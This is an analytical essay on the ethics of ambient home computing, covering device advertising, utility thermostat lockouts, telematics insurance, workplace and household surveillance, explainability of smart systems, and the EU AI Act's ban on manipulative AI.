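Echo Show owners also see advertisements when they have not asked for anything. Amazon's *Alexa Home Screen*, a specification for advertisers, explains that the display adapts to how far away the customer is. Within four feet, on devices with Alexa+, the advertisement is one of several cards on the home screen. Beyond four feet, or when the customer is moving around, it fills the screen in rotation with content such as weather and recipes. The display uses context awareness to place advertisements at the periphery of attention, where Weiser and Brown wanted to put information that people had chosen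 to live with.

Amazon's *Manage Ads and Other Suggested Content on Your Echo Devices* tells owners, "You can't turn off these ads". They can swipe past an advertisement, hide it for 30 days, or stop Amazon from using their interests to select it. Amazon labels paid items "Sponsored" at the bottom of the screen, but it doesn't label other suggestions that may also lead to a sale, including "Amazon Recommendations" and the household's frequent orders. In its review of Alexa+, Consumer Reports complained that the advertisements took over the whole screen and were "as irrelevant as ever". Their irrelevance is some evidence that the targeting is less accurate than its critics fear.

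In September 2025 Samsung began a pilot of advertisements on the screens of some American fridges, which cost $1,799 or more (Fortune, 2025). The pilot is cruder than the fridge Bohn and colleagues had imagined, which recommended recipes to suit a supermarket's discounts and collected reward points for stocking promoted brands. According to TechRadar's *Samsung launches ads on its smart fridges*, the company said the advertisements were "contextual or non-personal" and involved no tracking of consumers. Owners can turn them off completely in the settings, as Samsung's *How to turn off ads on a Family Hub smart fridge* explains, but Echo Show owners have no such option.

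Google promises to keep video, audio recordings and sensor readings from its home devices out of advertising, but it may use the text of requests to its Assistant to personalise advertisements unless people opt out. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2025) quotes a vice president as saying in December 2025 that the app for Gemini, the company's newer assistant, had no advertisements and that there were "no current plans to change that". This is a weak promise because it covers only current plans. It is also a year old and concerns the app, whereas the speakers run a separate service.

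### Forty per cent more than what?

On 19 August 2026 Amazon made Alexa+ free on compatible Fire TV devices in the United States, even for people without a Prime subscription. It also said customers were picking the assistant's top recommendation in searches "over 40% more" than with the original Alexa. This is rare evidence about an ambient assistant's influence on ordinary people, but it is hard to interpret because, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*, Amazon gave no starting rate, time window or method.

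A 40% relative rise in the share of searches that end in the top recommendation could be a rise from 10% to 14%, or from 50% to 70%. The new assistant changes the outcome of four searches in a hundred in the first case and twenty in the second. The starting rate could be anything up to about 71%, above which the new rate would exceed 100%.

The "40% more" figure may count picks per customer rather than the rate at which customers accept the first answer. Amazon reported in the same announcement that customers have nearly twice as many conversations with Alexa+ on Fire TV as they did with the old version. Somebody who used to make 100 searches and accept the first answer to 10 of them might now make 200 and accept 14. That would be 40% more picks, but their acceptance rate would have fallen from 10% to 7%. Rijo reads the figure as a rate, which is the more natural reading, but Amazon's wording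 allows both.

Even a clear rise in the rate would have several possible explanations, which can all apply at once. Alexa+ understands follow-up requests such as "something newer" or "with a female lead", so its first answer may be better. People may also accept the first answer to avoid scrolling, or the order may favour titles that Amazon wants people to watch.

Amazon could separate them with an experiment that randomly swapped the first two titles in a small share of searches. If people picked a film 30% of the time when it came first and 18% when it came second, the 12-percentage-point difference would be due to its position. Better answers would account for little of that gap, because the film is the same in both cases. Putting a film first can still help viewers by saving them time, as a good friend's first suggestion does. Amazon would therefore also need to check whether viewers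 finished the films and were glad they had, and whether the order changed when it left out its own earnings.

Amazon sells advertisers influence over what people choose to watch. Its *Fire TV* offers to reach viewers "as they decide what to watch". StreamTV Insider's *Amazon Fire TV intros new options for advertisers, including contextual sponsored tiles* reported in 2023 that advertisers could place a tile in Fire TV's voice search results. Amazon's *Self Service Sponsored Tiles ads now available on Alexa+* (2026) announced that film and television companies could also buy tiles in Alexa+ answers on the Echo Show. By Amazon's account, these tiles appear alongside the ordinary results. Amazon's announcement of the 40% figure, however, does not mention advertising or indicate that anyone pays for the top recommendation.

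That sales page also reports that adding Fire TV to a streaming campaign raised the purchase rate sixfold. Amazon took the figure from records of past campaigns, so much of the difference may come from who saw the advertisements. People who saw both the Fire TV and streaming advertisements probably watch more television, and may already have been more likely to buy. The June announcement's smaller claim, that adding conversational prompts to a brand's advertisement raised conversions (mostly purchases) by 6%, is easier to believe, but neither figure is a substitute for a published trial.

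### When the utility locks the thermostat

Bohn and colleagues expected institutions as well as shops to want some control. They imagined products that would no longer be completely "loyal" to their owners because the products would also enforce the rules of insurers, manufacturers or the courts. For example, a car might not let its driver get out in a no-parking zone. They accepted that a congested city might want such a system, but it would need an override for a driver taking an injured person to hospital.

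Xcel Energy, a utility in Colorado, paid customers to let it adjust their thermostats when demand for electricity was high. The local television station Denver7 reported that they received $100 for joining and $25 a year after that. Customers could normally override an adjustment. But on the hot afternoon of 30 August 2022, when an unexpected outage reduced supply, about 22,000 households could not change their thermostats for hours. Some reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). Xcel said that the programme was voluntary and that it had never blocked overrides before in the programme's six years.

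The utility has a strong case. Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment, and when they can't, operators may have to cut off whole districts. A blackout stops lifts and medical equipment as well as air conditioning, and it affects people who never joined any programme. If each of the 22,000 homes used one kilowatt less, demand would fall by 22 megawatts. One household that overrides the change has no noticeable effect on that total, so each has a reason to do it and hope that the neighbours won't. A lock prevents this because no household can override the change.

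The lock's benefit depends on how many people would have used the override. If one household in ten would have used it, the lock preserved 2.2 of the 22 megawatts. That might matter in an emergency, but the lock would be hard to justify on an ordinary afternoon. Occupants of the Ontario homes described earlier rarely overrode their thermostats, though they faced milder changes.

The weak point is consent, because customers had signed up for adjustments and had learned over six summers that they could cancel one. The person who took the $100 may also have been in an air-conditioned office that afternoon while a parent or a baby was at home. Xcel could have offered two contracts, paying more to households that gave up the override in emergencies, and kept the override for any household with a frail member. This would have reduced the power saved by a few kilowatts but made the remaining consent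 much more convincing.

### Insurers and the price of refusing

Car insurance usually relies on rough categories such as age and address, so careful drivers pay more because the insurer can't tell how they drive. Bohn and colleagues describe an alternative in which a car reports how its owner drives and parks, and a dashboard meter might display the current premium. Safe drivers would pay less, and everyone would have a reason to slow down. Those who benefit may include young people who drive more safely than others their age.

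Bohn and colleagues argue that people who refuse to share data would face higher premiums as others left the pool. In a hypothetical group of five drivers, the expected claims are $200, $300, $400, $500 and $600 a year. The insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay, and anyone who shares data pays their own expected cost.

| Round | Drivers still refusing | Premium for refusing | Who then decides to share |
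|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200, $300, $400, $500, $600 | $400 | $200, $300 |
| 2 | $400, $500, $600 | $500 | $400 |
| 3 | $500, $600 | $550 | $500 |
| 4 | $600 | $600 | nobody |

The $400 driver would have broken even by sharing in the first round, and shares only in the second, once refusing costs more. By the end, anyone who refuses pays as much as the worst driver in the group. Nobody forces the safest driver to share her data, but if she values her privacy and refuses, the insurer cannot tell her from the worst driver, and she could pay up to three times what she costs to insure. In practice the process would probably stop sooner, because sensors predict accidents imperfectly and many people never get round to switching. Bohn and colleagues thought drivers on low incomes would have the least freedom to refuse.

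That argument assumes that drivers know they are making a choice. In March 2024 the journalist Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* that the insurance on Kenn Dahl's leased Chevrolet Bolt had gone up by 21%. The data company LexisNexis had a file on 640 trips that he or his wife had made in six months, including details of hard braking and speeding. The data came from General Motors, which had promoted its Smart Driver feature as a way for drivers to improve their driving. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that GM had used a misleading process to enrol customers. GM had already ended the programme.

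The feature let drivers get feedback on their driving, as its description promised. Insurers also used the same readings, but drivers could not tell this from inside the car. The file also combined two people's trips. If one spouse brakes hard and the other does not, the car's record describes neither of them accurately, and both may pay higher premiums because of it.

### Heat sensors under the desk

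As Brey points out, the organisation usually owns the system at work, so the system is likely to reflect the organisation's idea of what is needed. Journalists at the *Daily Telegraph* in London arrived one Monday in January 2016 to find small boxes under their desks. The boxes, sold as OccupEye, used heat and motion to detect whether anybody was sitting there. The *Guardian* reported that managers said they wanted to reduce heating, lighting and cooling when few people were in. The managers had not asked the staff first. The journalists and their union objected, and management withdrew the boxes the same day.

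The stated purpose was sensible, since offices waste energy on empty rooms, and Mozer's house had used much the same information to turn off lights. But a record that nobody has been at desk 14 since two o'clock is equally useful to a manager who wants to know how long a reporter spends at lunch. Staff had only management's word that it would not use the record that way. A count of people per floor would have worked nearly as well for planning the heating and been almost useless for discipline, so by choosing desk-level sensors the company lost trust among its staff for little gain.

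The *Telegraph*'s staff had a union, a press interested in their story and boxes they could see. Cleaners working for a contractor, in a building with sensors in the ceiling, would have found it harder to get the same result.

### Whose temperature?

Interests also differ within homes. Brey noticed that most scenarios of the time gave each object a single user who was also its owner, although living rooms have several users. A shared heating system would need a compromise setting, perhaps the average of everyone's preferences.

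If a shared thermostat uses the mean of the temperatures people ask for, someone can gain by exaggerating. Suppose three people want 18°C, 21°C and 22°C. The mean is 20.3°C, but if the third person claims to want 25°C, it rises to 21.3°C, closer to what they really want. The median, or middle value, stays at 21°C whatever the third person claims above that, and nobody gains by lying. But the median ignores how much each person minds. If the third person is a grandmother who gets ill in a cold room, the other two can outvote her every day. A family would normally settle this by talking, and a thermostat that computes a fair temperature may make them less likely to do so.

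Most homes have a simpler rule: whoever set up the device decides. For *Who's In Control?* (2019), Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner studied 18 people in shared smart homes, using interviews and short questionnaires during daily life, and found that the person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and repairing them. Participants voiced few worries about privacy from the people they lived with, but most were installers, who had the least to worry about. The earlier study of Nest owners was also biased towards installers, and its participants included the man who would not let the thermostat learn from his family.

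The installer often gains power over the others innocently, because somebody has to create the account and the others may be glad to avoid the chore. But if the lights stop responding while the installer is away, everyone else has to wait. They may also have no easy way to find out what the system has recorded about them.

That power can become dangerous in an abusive relationship. For a 2018 *New York Times* article, Nellie Bowles interviewed more than 30 people, including victims, their lawyers and shelter workers. Women described air conditioners switching off by themselves, door codes changing every day and a doorbell ringing when nobody was there. Their partners or former partners were controlling the devices through an app, in some cases after moving out. The interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they do show that it takes no technical skill, because the abuser uses the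 product as designed, with a valid password.

Remote control also makes the abuse hard to prove. A woman who tells the police that someone is using her thermostat to torment her may sound confused, and the app that could confirm what she says is on her abuser's phone. Advocates warned Bowles that removing the devices can provoke an abuser, who will notice at once that he has lost access. A shared log that every adult in the home could read would help some victims, but it would also give an abuser another way to monitor them.

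### Children, guests and nannies

Bohn and colleagues give an example of how a family system can unintentionally reveal people's private activities to each other. You tell your grandmother that you will spend the weekend alone, but the house's activity log records a visiting friend. The friend is in a worse position than you, because they never agreed to be recorded and probably don't know the log exists. An Echo Show that enlarges its advertisements when people step back may also do so for a guest, not just its owner.

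People who work in other people's homes can't treat cameras as lightly as a dinner guest can. Julia Bernd and colleagues interviewed 25 nannies in the United States for *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes* (2022). The nannies' attitudes to cameras often depended on what their employers did with the recordings and on how good the relationship already was. A camera can protect a nanny against a false accusation, or let a parent criticise her from the office all day. She may be able to ask about cameras before she takes the job, but if she needs the work, she is in a poor position to set conditions.

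Parents have a good claim to control some of what surrounds a child. Bohn and colleagues mention location sensors in children's clothes, which would keep parents from losing their children in a crowd. It is hard to object to this for a four-year-old, but a sixteen-year-old could reasonably object to the same sensor. Growing up involves being in more places without one's parents, and the sensor will keep tracking a child who has outgrown the need for it unless somebody designs it to stop at a certain age.

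Smart toys may also serve outside interests. Bohn and colleagues asked who would decide what a smart toy tells children, perhaps without their parents' knowledge. They thought the obvious risk was that toys would encourage children to want more toys, and that a more serious risk was the moral values a toy might convey during play. More hopefully, they suggested that a consumer organisation could link a product's electronic label to its own information, such as an allergy warning, instead of the manufacturer's. Parents could then choose which source to use.

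### Letting somebody else take over

Some people are better off when someone else controls their surroundings. Brey opens his article with a car that detects a child seat on the passenger side and disables the airbag, because the airbag could kill the baby in a crash. The baby can't consent, and the parent might forget to turn the airbag off. The manufacturer, the insurer and the family all want the baby to be safe, and almost nobody would want a distracted driver to have an override within reach.

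Care of frail adults is less simple, but the benefits can be just as large. Suppose a man of 84 with a failing memory has twice left a pan on a lit stove. A sensor that turns the stove off and alerts his daughter gives other people some control over his kitchen. Without it, his family may decide that he cannot live alone, and in a care home he would lose much more control, including over his meals, his visitors and when he gets up. The sensor also benefits his neighbours in the building by reducing the risk of fire. Brey notes that treatment at home also frees hospital beds, which is good for other patients, although it gives the hospital a reason to recommend it even to people who would be safer on a ward.

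As with Miriam's pill bottle, the risk is that his family would use a record of small failures to move him out. The size of that risk depends mostly on what the system sends. The stove sensor needs to report a pan left on the heat, but not that he ate toast for dinner or was up at three in the morning. A system built from cameras could easily report those things too, and a worried daughter might want it to. While he can still follow the discussion, he can agree with her on which messages she gets and who else may read them. A neighbour or a doctor who isn't paying for the system could check with him every few months that the arrangement still suits him.

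## Can people see, question and stop what an embedded system does?

A doctor who checks every few months that the stove sensor still suits the old man needs some way to find out what it has been doing. The less attention a system draws, the fewer chances people have to notice its mistakes. A desktop program usually goes wrong on a screen in front of the person using it, but a sensor behind the stove could send the daughter a note about every meal for a year before anyone in the kitchen noticed.

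Jones, Hara and Augusto ask in *eFRIEND*, their ethical guidelines for engineers, whether invisible technology must become more visible to address people's concerns about it. Nguyen and Mynatt argue in *Privacy Mirrors* that the danger lies in interfaces that don't give people enough awareness and control to understand a system and shape what it does.

Weiser wrote in 1991 that "you'll never be able to shut off everything in the room at once". He was explaining why operating systems would have to accept new software while they were running, but the remark also applies to the room's occupants, who have no main switch for the computers around them. According to Kevin Kelly's 1994 book *Out of Control*, staff in the early trials at PARC often left their offices to escape the telephone calls that followed them around, because they felt imprisoned by always being findable.

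### Notice and consent

Four properties make ubiquitous computing an especially hard case for privacy, according to Langheinrich (2001), in *Privacy by Design*:

- Ubiquity: the computers are everywhere, so their designers' decisions affect people whether they are crossing a street or sitting in their living room.
- Invisibility: people have trouble telling when they are dealing with a computer, or when one is monitoring them.
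- Sensing: small sensors can record good sound and video, and might in future detect stress, fear or excitement.
- Memory amplification: software could store everything people do and say, and let somebody search it later.

A sensor does more harm when it is both hidden and able to store what it records. People can avoid a camera they can see, and a sensor that stores nothing does limited harm. Langheinrich gives the example of a coffee cup that records conversations as a memory aid for its owner. She accidentally leaves it in the office of a colleague, who has no reason to suspect it, and learns that evening that the colleague spent much of the day gossiping about her.

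Langheinrich proposed that devices should broadcast what they collect in a standard format, so that a visitor's device could compare the announcement with her preferences. A building could make one announcement at the front door for everything inside. But he did not object to owners overstating what they collect, so an owner could declare that every room records sound even if only a few do. A cautious owner would probably declare everything, and the visitor would learn nothing about the room she was in.

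Consent is harder still. If 200 devices on a busy street each asked a pedestrian for permission, and each answer took five seconds, she would spend nearly 17 minutes answering. In a public building, the problem is the lack of an alternative. Someone who has to go in to renew a residence permit cannot walk away, so her "yes" is weak evidence that she accepts the tracking. Langheinrich thought that asking for consent with only one option "comes dangerously close to blackmailing".

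He wanted to make it easy to refuse. A building that tracks visitors to give them directions should be able to stop tracking one of them without shutting her out or turning off the service for everybody else. A meeting recorder could mute the voices of people who had not agreed and obscure their faces, but it would have to identify them to do so. The Classroom 2000 project at Georgia Tech avoided this problem by focusing its recordings on the teacher and deliberately capturing students' voices and faces at low quality. The software didn't have to recognise anyone, though students' questions were presumably harder to make out.

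### Lights, seams and glasses

A recording light is the simplest form of notice, and it works for a guest who has no app or account. It shows that a camera is on, but not who receives the pictures or how long they keep them. If software controls the light, a fault or an intruder could leave it off while the camera runs. Wiring the light to the camera's power supply prevents that, but someone can still cover the light with tape. Weiser (1995) acknowledged in *The Technologist's Responsibilities and Social Change* that engineers can rarely build safeguards that nobody can remove. He thought people's commitment kept safeguards in place, so he wanted engineers to tell the public when they were building something dangerous.

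Indicator lights also stop being useful if they are always on. A speaker that listens all day for its wake word would need a permanent light, which the household would soon stop noticing.

Seamful design gives people notice of a system's limits by deliberately displaying gaps in coverage and uncertain readings. Weiser (1994) listed "seamless" as a misleading concept in slides for a talk, although people associate him with seamless computing. The Nest owner whose study reached 80°F because the motion sensor missed him might have found the problem within a minute if he had seen a floor plan with the sensor's range shaded in and the time it last detected somebody. The display would take up some of the attention that the thermostat was supposed to save, and it could also help a burglar find blind spots. In an office, staff could use it to find a corner where nobody is tracking them, which is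 a disadvantage for the employer but may benefit the staff.

Camera glasses are a harder case, because the people who most need notice are strangers who may be in view for only a few seconds. For the coffee cup, Langheinrich proposed a rule he called proximity, under which a device may record only while its owner is present, as if the owner had a perfect memory. This would have protected the gossiping colleague, but glasses are nearly always with their wearer, so the rule would let them record everybody. Langheinrich also pointed out that friends can play a stored recording of a conversation to people who were never there.

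His companion rule, locality, would keep information in the building where a device collected it. He compared this to a village where everyone knows everyone else's business but outsiders struggle to learn it. VisionClaw would break this rule because its pictures go to a company's servers. A light on the frame might show a passer-by that the camera is on. She could reasonably assume the wearer was taking a photograph, but the light would look the same if an assistant were saving the scene to search years later.

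In *A Privacy Awareness System for Ubiquitous Computing Environments*, Langheinrich argued that perfect technical protection is hardly achievable, so designers should help people respect each other's privacy and rely on social and legal norms for the rest. For smart glasses, this could mean letting a bystander pause the camera with a spoken phrase or gesture. But that would also take the assistant away from the wearer, who may be blind and using it to cross the road. In that case, a request the wearer can decline seems better than a command, but it protects the bystander only if the wearer agrees to it.

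### Before, during and after

People need to know what a system is doing even after they have noticed it and agreed to it. Bellotti and Edwards's *Intelligibility and Accountability*, written at PARC in 2001, is the standard account of this. In its opening example, someone is dictating a document in a building that can locate people, and a caller asks to be connected. Whether the building should put the call through depends on who is calling, whether the document is a resignation letter, and perhaps what the person dictating is wearing. No sensor can supply all of this information, so the system has to let the person decide, and they can decide well only if they understand what it proposes to do.

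Bellotti and Edwards drew two requirements from this. A system is intelligible if it can represent to its users what it knows, how it knows it, and what it is doing about it. Their second requirement, accountability, applies when a system acts between people. It should then make each person's identity and actions visible to those they affect. They set out four principles for meeting these requirements:

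1. Tell people what the system can do and how it currently interprets the situation.
2. Give feedback, both on what will happen and on what has happened.
3. Disclose who is doing what, particularly with information that isn't public.
4. Give people control over actions that affect them, especially where interests conflict.

An ordinary thermostat makes its operation partly visible by displaying its target temperature. If the room is hot and the setting is reasonable, the occupant can deduce that the cooling is broken. If the thermostat were hidden and had no display, it might control the temperature just as well, but the occupant could not tell a fault from a bad setting.

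The house that dimmed its lights so gradually that its occupant missed her sister's call could meet the requirements as follows:

- Before: at nine o'clock the speaker plays, "The lights will start to dim at ten, because you slept five hours last night and have a meeting at eight. Say 'not tonight' to cancel."
- During: a panel by the door glows amber and displays "Dimming for sleep. Messages on hold", with a button to stop both.
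- After: in the morning the panel displays "Dimmed from 10:00 to 10:50. Three messages held, one from your sister", with an option to let her messages through in future.

One drawback of the announcement is that everyone else in the room learns how badly she slept. A message on her phone would be more private, but then a guest wouldn't know why the room was getting darker.

Bellotti and Edwards had a personal reason to want systems to tell people when they are being tracked. PEPYS, a system at Xerox's EuroPARC laboratory, recorded people's movements and was often wrong about what they were doing, but gave them no feedback. One of the researchers found out that it had been tracking her before she volunteered to use it.

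One example used to argue for accountability is a system at Apple that played sounds when other people opened the shared folders on a user's hard drive. The sounds alerted users without changing who had access. Users had chosen to share the folders, but some were disturbed to discover how often strangers looked through them.

### Do explanations help?

Experiments with context-aware systems suggest that people understand them better if they can ask why the system did something, or why it did not. Software can answer the first question by recording which event triggered each action and tracing the action back to that event. "Why didn't the heating come on?" is harder to answer because there is no event to trace. The software has to choose which of many unmet conditions to mention, because listing them all would not help.

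Explanations can also backfire. In one experiment, they improved people's impressions of applications that were highly certain, but worsened their impressions of applications that behaved appropriately while displaying low certainty. The heater detector was right to ask the resident at a probability of 28%, but a message reading "28% sure you left the heater on" makes it look incompetent. Manufacturers would get better reviews by leaving such figures out, although residents could use them to decide whether to get up and check. A message such as "Heater on, no movement for 20 minutes" might be a fair compromise, since it gives the resident evidence she can judge for herself.

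Many people will not read explanations. *Are Explanations Always Important* reports interviews with 21 people about low-cost intelligent systems already in use. They tended to expect that viewing an explanation would be more trouble than it was worth, and they could sometimes understand a system without one. Skipping explanations can be rational. Suppose an explanation takes 20 seconds to read, and one in 50 reveals a problem that would otherwise waste five minutes. The reader then spends 20 seconds on each explanation to save an average of six, which is an average net loss of 14 seconds.

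That sum counts only the reader's own time and leaves out the rare case in which the mistake is serious. If the fault affects 10,000 homes, one customer who reads the explanation and complains may save everyone else from having to do the same. An explanation can therefore be worth providing even if hardly anyone opens it, as long as it is available when something goes wrong. Vermeulen warns in a doctoral thesis on intelligibility and control that people who can neither understand a system's response nor intervene may lose trust in it and eventually stop engaging with it.

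### When a language model does the explaining

Language models make explanations much easier to ask for. A resident can ask "Why is the hall light on?" in her own words, follow it with "But I was in bed", and get an answer that takes both into account. Earlier systems could answer only the questions their designers had anticipated.

However, the answer may give the wrong cause. Suppose the light came on at two in the morning because the cat walked past the motion sensor. If the model's context window contains the household's habits but not the sensor log, its answer might be that the resident usually gets up around that time. This is plausible, and she has no reason to doubt it. Adding the log would prevent this mistake. But when the model itself made the decision, the log records only its inputs and outputs. The model's later explanation is also generated text, and may include a factor that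 did not affect the decision.

Bellotti and Edwards foresaw part of this problem. Engineers of the time liked to separate the application people used from the components that sensed and drew conclusions, so that they could reuse the components. Bellotti and Edwards objected that an application cut off from its own reasoning can't usefully explain it. VisionClaw's spoken reports have a similar weakness, because they can only be as good as what its separate agent passes back. This may be one reason participants wanted more feedback.

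Engineers can test an explanation by replaying the situation. Suppose an assistant held back a message and gave an early meeting as the reason. Engineers could replay the recorded situation 100 times unchanged and 100 times with the meeting deleted from the calendar. They would need many runs because a model's output can vary. If the assistant holds the message 90 times with the meeting and 88 times without it, the meeting had almost no effect and the explanation is false. If the number falls from 90 to 10, the explanation is probably sound. ProAgent's developers ran a similar test on stored preferences, but it showed only that preferences mattered overall, not whether they explained any particular message.

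Replaying a decision to check an explanation requires a stored copy of everything the model received, which for smart glasses includes pictures of strangers. A household that deletes its recordings every night for privacy can no longer check the previous day's explanations.

Bellotti and Edwards also predicted that systems that rely on clever machine interpretation were "destined to fail". That now looks too strong, as do Rogers's similar doubts. But even a model that recognises a resignation letter can't infer whether the writer would welcome a particular caller if the writer hasn't decided.

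### Rules that people write themselves

One way to avoid doubtful explanations is to let people write the rules, but even a simple rule can be ambiguous. "If I am in the living room, then turn on the television" has at least two meanings. The software may apply the rule only when the person enters the room, or for as long as they are there. If they switch the television off to read, under the first meaning it stays off until they leave the room and return. Under the second, it comes back on at the next check, perhaps within a minute.

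She may assume that the television will turn off when she leaves, because the reason for having it on has gone, but her rule doesn't cover that either. If her husband has a rule that turns the television off after ten, somebody has to decide which rule takes priority. People may understand each rule and still be unable to predict what the rules will do together. With 20 rules, there are 190 pairs that could conflict.

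A preview would catch many of these mistakes. Before accepting the rule, the software could apply it to last week's sensor records and report that the rule would have turned the television on 31 times, four of them after midnight. Bellotti and Edwards call this feedforward, information about what will happen if the user goes ahead. A preview again depends on keeping records, and it may miss situations that didn't occur last week, such as a visit from the grandchildren.

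### Choosing how much the system does

Householders don't have to choose between writing every rule and leaving everything to the software. Ball and Callaghan (2011), in *Perceptions of Autonomy*, described four levels of machine initiative in an online survey. At the lowest, the user writes all the rules. At the next, the user writes them and the software can suggest some. At the third, the software learns rules from the user's behaviour, but they take effect only after the user confirms them. At the highest, the software both writes and activates them. The 159 respondents gave different answers for different household systems:

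| System | User alone | User writes, software suggests | Software writes, user confirms | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 13% | 29% | 36% | 20% |
| Heating | 13% | 30% | 39% | 16% |
| Entertainment | 28% | 37% | 25% | 11% |
| Security | 13% | 29% | 33% | 24% |
| Energy use | 3% | 28% | 39% | 28% |

Most people wanted to share the work, and they wanted more control over entertainment, which depends on taste and mood. A Finnish study that Ball and Callaghan cite found a similar pattern. Participants were happy to delegate waking up but not going to bed, because bedtime varies with mood, television and much else.

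Earlier in the same survey, more than 80% of respondents had rated the lowest level useful or very useful, compared with about 60% for the highest. Ball and Callaghan treat the later preference for more automation as a change of opinion, but the difference between the questions may also explain it. A person can rate manual control as very useful as a backup and still not want to use it every day. The sample was better educated and more technical than the public, with 56% reporting at least some programming experience, and respondents were judging a home they had seen only in a video.

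Ball and Callaghan then built a working version in the iSpace, an experimental two-bedroom flat at the University of Essex. *Explorations of Autonomy* (Ball and Callaghan, 2012) explains how it separates the levels. Each rule has a confidence between 0 and 1 and takes effect only when this reaches a threshold, such as 0.9. A rule the software has learned might start at 0.1 and gain 0.1 each time the user repeats the action. At the highest level, it would take effect at the ninth occurrence, ignoring a slow decay in confidence over time. At the third level, the software can raise confidence only to 0.75, so the rule needs the user's approval to reach the threshold. Rules that the user writes always have a confidence of 1.

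This would have helped the Nest owner whose pregnant daughter came to stay. If he turned the temperature down once a day, software at the highest level would adopt a new routine on the ninth day. At the third level, it would reach its limit on the eighth day and ask him about the change, and he could reply that it was only for her visit.

People in the trials liked the third level for much the same reason, because the software "put it in writing first". They worried much less about control there than at the highest level, where some said they would find unexpected actions "quite scary". But some expected repeated suggestions to annoy them, and others were afraid of breaking the system if they wrote the rules themselves. Many would let the system control the lights but not the curtains, which might open at an embarrassing moment. The paper gives no counts for these views, so it is better evidence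 of the range of concerns than of how common each one is.

Bellotti and Edwards, like Horvitz, think the control a system gives people should depend on how uncertain it is, but they put more emphasis on how easily people can correct it. They would have a system offer a choice when it has no real basis for a guess, and act when it has only slight doubt, provided that correcting it is easy. Their example is automatic correction in Microsoft Word, which they thought was usually right but infuriating because it was so hard to stop. People can tolerate mediocre guesses if overriding them takes one word, but even good guesses become risky when the override is four menus deep.

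### Actions, learning and sensing

An override usually stops an action, but a person may also want to stop the system from learning or sensing. Many participants in the iSpace trials wanted to turn the software down when visitors came, so that it would neither apply their private routines nor learn from their guests. Its lowest level prevents both. Some participants worried that outsiders could get their data even at this level. Their worry was reasonable, because a rule written by the user, such as turning on the lights in an occupied room, still needs a sensor to detect the occupant.

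A physical control is more convincing than a software one. A shutter over a lens works even if the software is faulty or somebody else controls the account, and a guest can see from across the room that it is closed. A switch that cuts the power to a microphone is just as effective but harder to check by looking. Both also disable the sensor's useful functions. If an elderly man closes the shutter while he dresses and forgets to open it, the camera won't detect a fall that evening. A shutter that reopened by itself would prevent this, but he could no longer rely on it to stay closed.

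Processing data on the device allows the sensor to stay on while fewer recordings leave the home. The device has to run a smaller model than a data centre could, and may make more mistakes. Local processing does little for privacy between people in the same household, since the person who installed the device can still read the results. Occupants also can't tell by looking at a device whether it processes data locally or uploads everything, so they have to trust the manufacturer.

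A determined household could connect all its devices to a single switch. Weiser's remark would still be true, because the switch would not control a neighbour's doorbell camera or a guest's smart glasses.

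## What can laws and outside inspectors check?

A household cannot switch off its neighbour's doorbell camera or read the software in its own speaker. To check what these devices do, it depends on regulators, who can demand a company's records, and on researchers, who can record what a device sends over the network. Before most of these devices existed, European researchers had begun asking what the law would have to cover.

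### The dark scenarios

In the ISTAG scenarios, everything worked, and Maria walked through immigration without stopping. For a later EU project, Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence (SWAMI), technologists, sociologists, economists and lawyers wrote four "dark scenarios" in which similar technology fails or somebody abuses it. In one, thieves steal data from a multinational company that had wrongly believed it was secure. The project finished in July 2006.

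CORDIS's *The potential dangers of ambient intelligence* lists five areas the project thought were under threat: privacy, identity, security, trust and the digital divide. The project's report treated surveillance as a precondition of ambient intelligence, because a system cannot anticipate people without constantly recording where they are and what they do. In *Legal safeguards for ambient intelligence. Some privacy aspects*, De Hert, Gutwirth and Moscibroda concluded that the law of the time did not always address the problems in the scenarios they examined.

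Several safeguards of the kind SWAMI recommended are now law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a company that loses personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Companies must also assess risky uses of data before they start, and build data protection into their products and default settings. These rules cover the stolen-data scenario fairly well.

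The law has done less about profiling. The GDPR's strictest rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. A house that dims its lights early may make hundreds of decisions a week, but probably none would have effects that significant.

### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act addresses influence more directly by banning certain manipulative AI systems. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025.

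Suppose a speaker estimates from a woman's voice and wristband how tired she is. Its software has found that tired people accept more offers, so it saves its sales prompts for those moments, and nobody has told her. To apply the ban, a regulator would have to establish four things:

1. The system uses a subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one. She can hear the prompt and its content is true, so the case rests on the timing. The guidelines include techniques that exploit circumstances in which people are easier to influence, and fatigue seems to be one.
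2. The technique materially distorts behaviour, as its objective or its effect. Because an effect is enough, the company could not defend itself by saying that the software had discovered the timing without help.
3. It does so by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, and she takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

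The third element requires statistical evidence. Suppose people accept 2% of prompts when rested and 5% when tired. If tiredness explains the whole difference, about three in five of the purchases they make when tired would not have happened had they been rested. But people are more tired in the evening, when they may also be more interested in herbal tea. The regulator would need to compare tired and rested people at the same time of day, and only the company is likely to have that comparison.

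The fourth element would probably decide the case. If the woman hears 100 prompts a year, the three extra purchases at €15 each cost her €45, which is hardly significant harm to one person. Across 100,000 households it comes to €4.5 million, and the Act mentions harm to groups. Under the guidelines, regulators should also consider how many people a practice affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm is reversible. Even so, a regulator would have a much easier case if the speaker were selling high-interest loans.

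The ban is therefore narrower than the philosophers' idea of manipulation. The bedtime prompt that waited until its user was upset met the definition Jacobs uses, but an early night does her no significant harm. The guidelines include a similar example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which they do not class as likely to cause significant harm.

Two related rules also don't cover the speaker. One bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The other requires businesses that use an emotion recognition system to tell the people they use it on, but the Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, partly to exclude systems that detect drowsy drivers.

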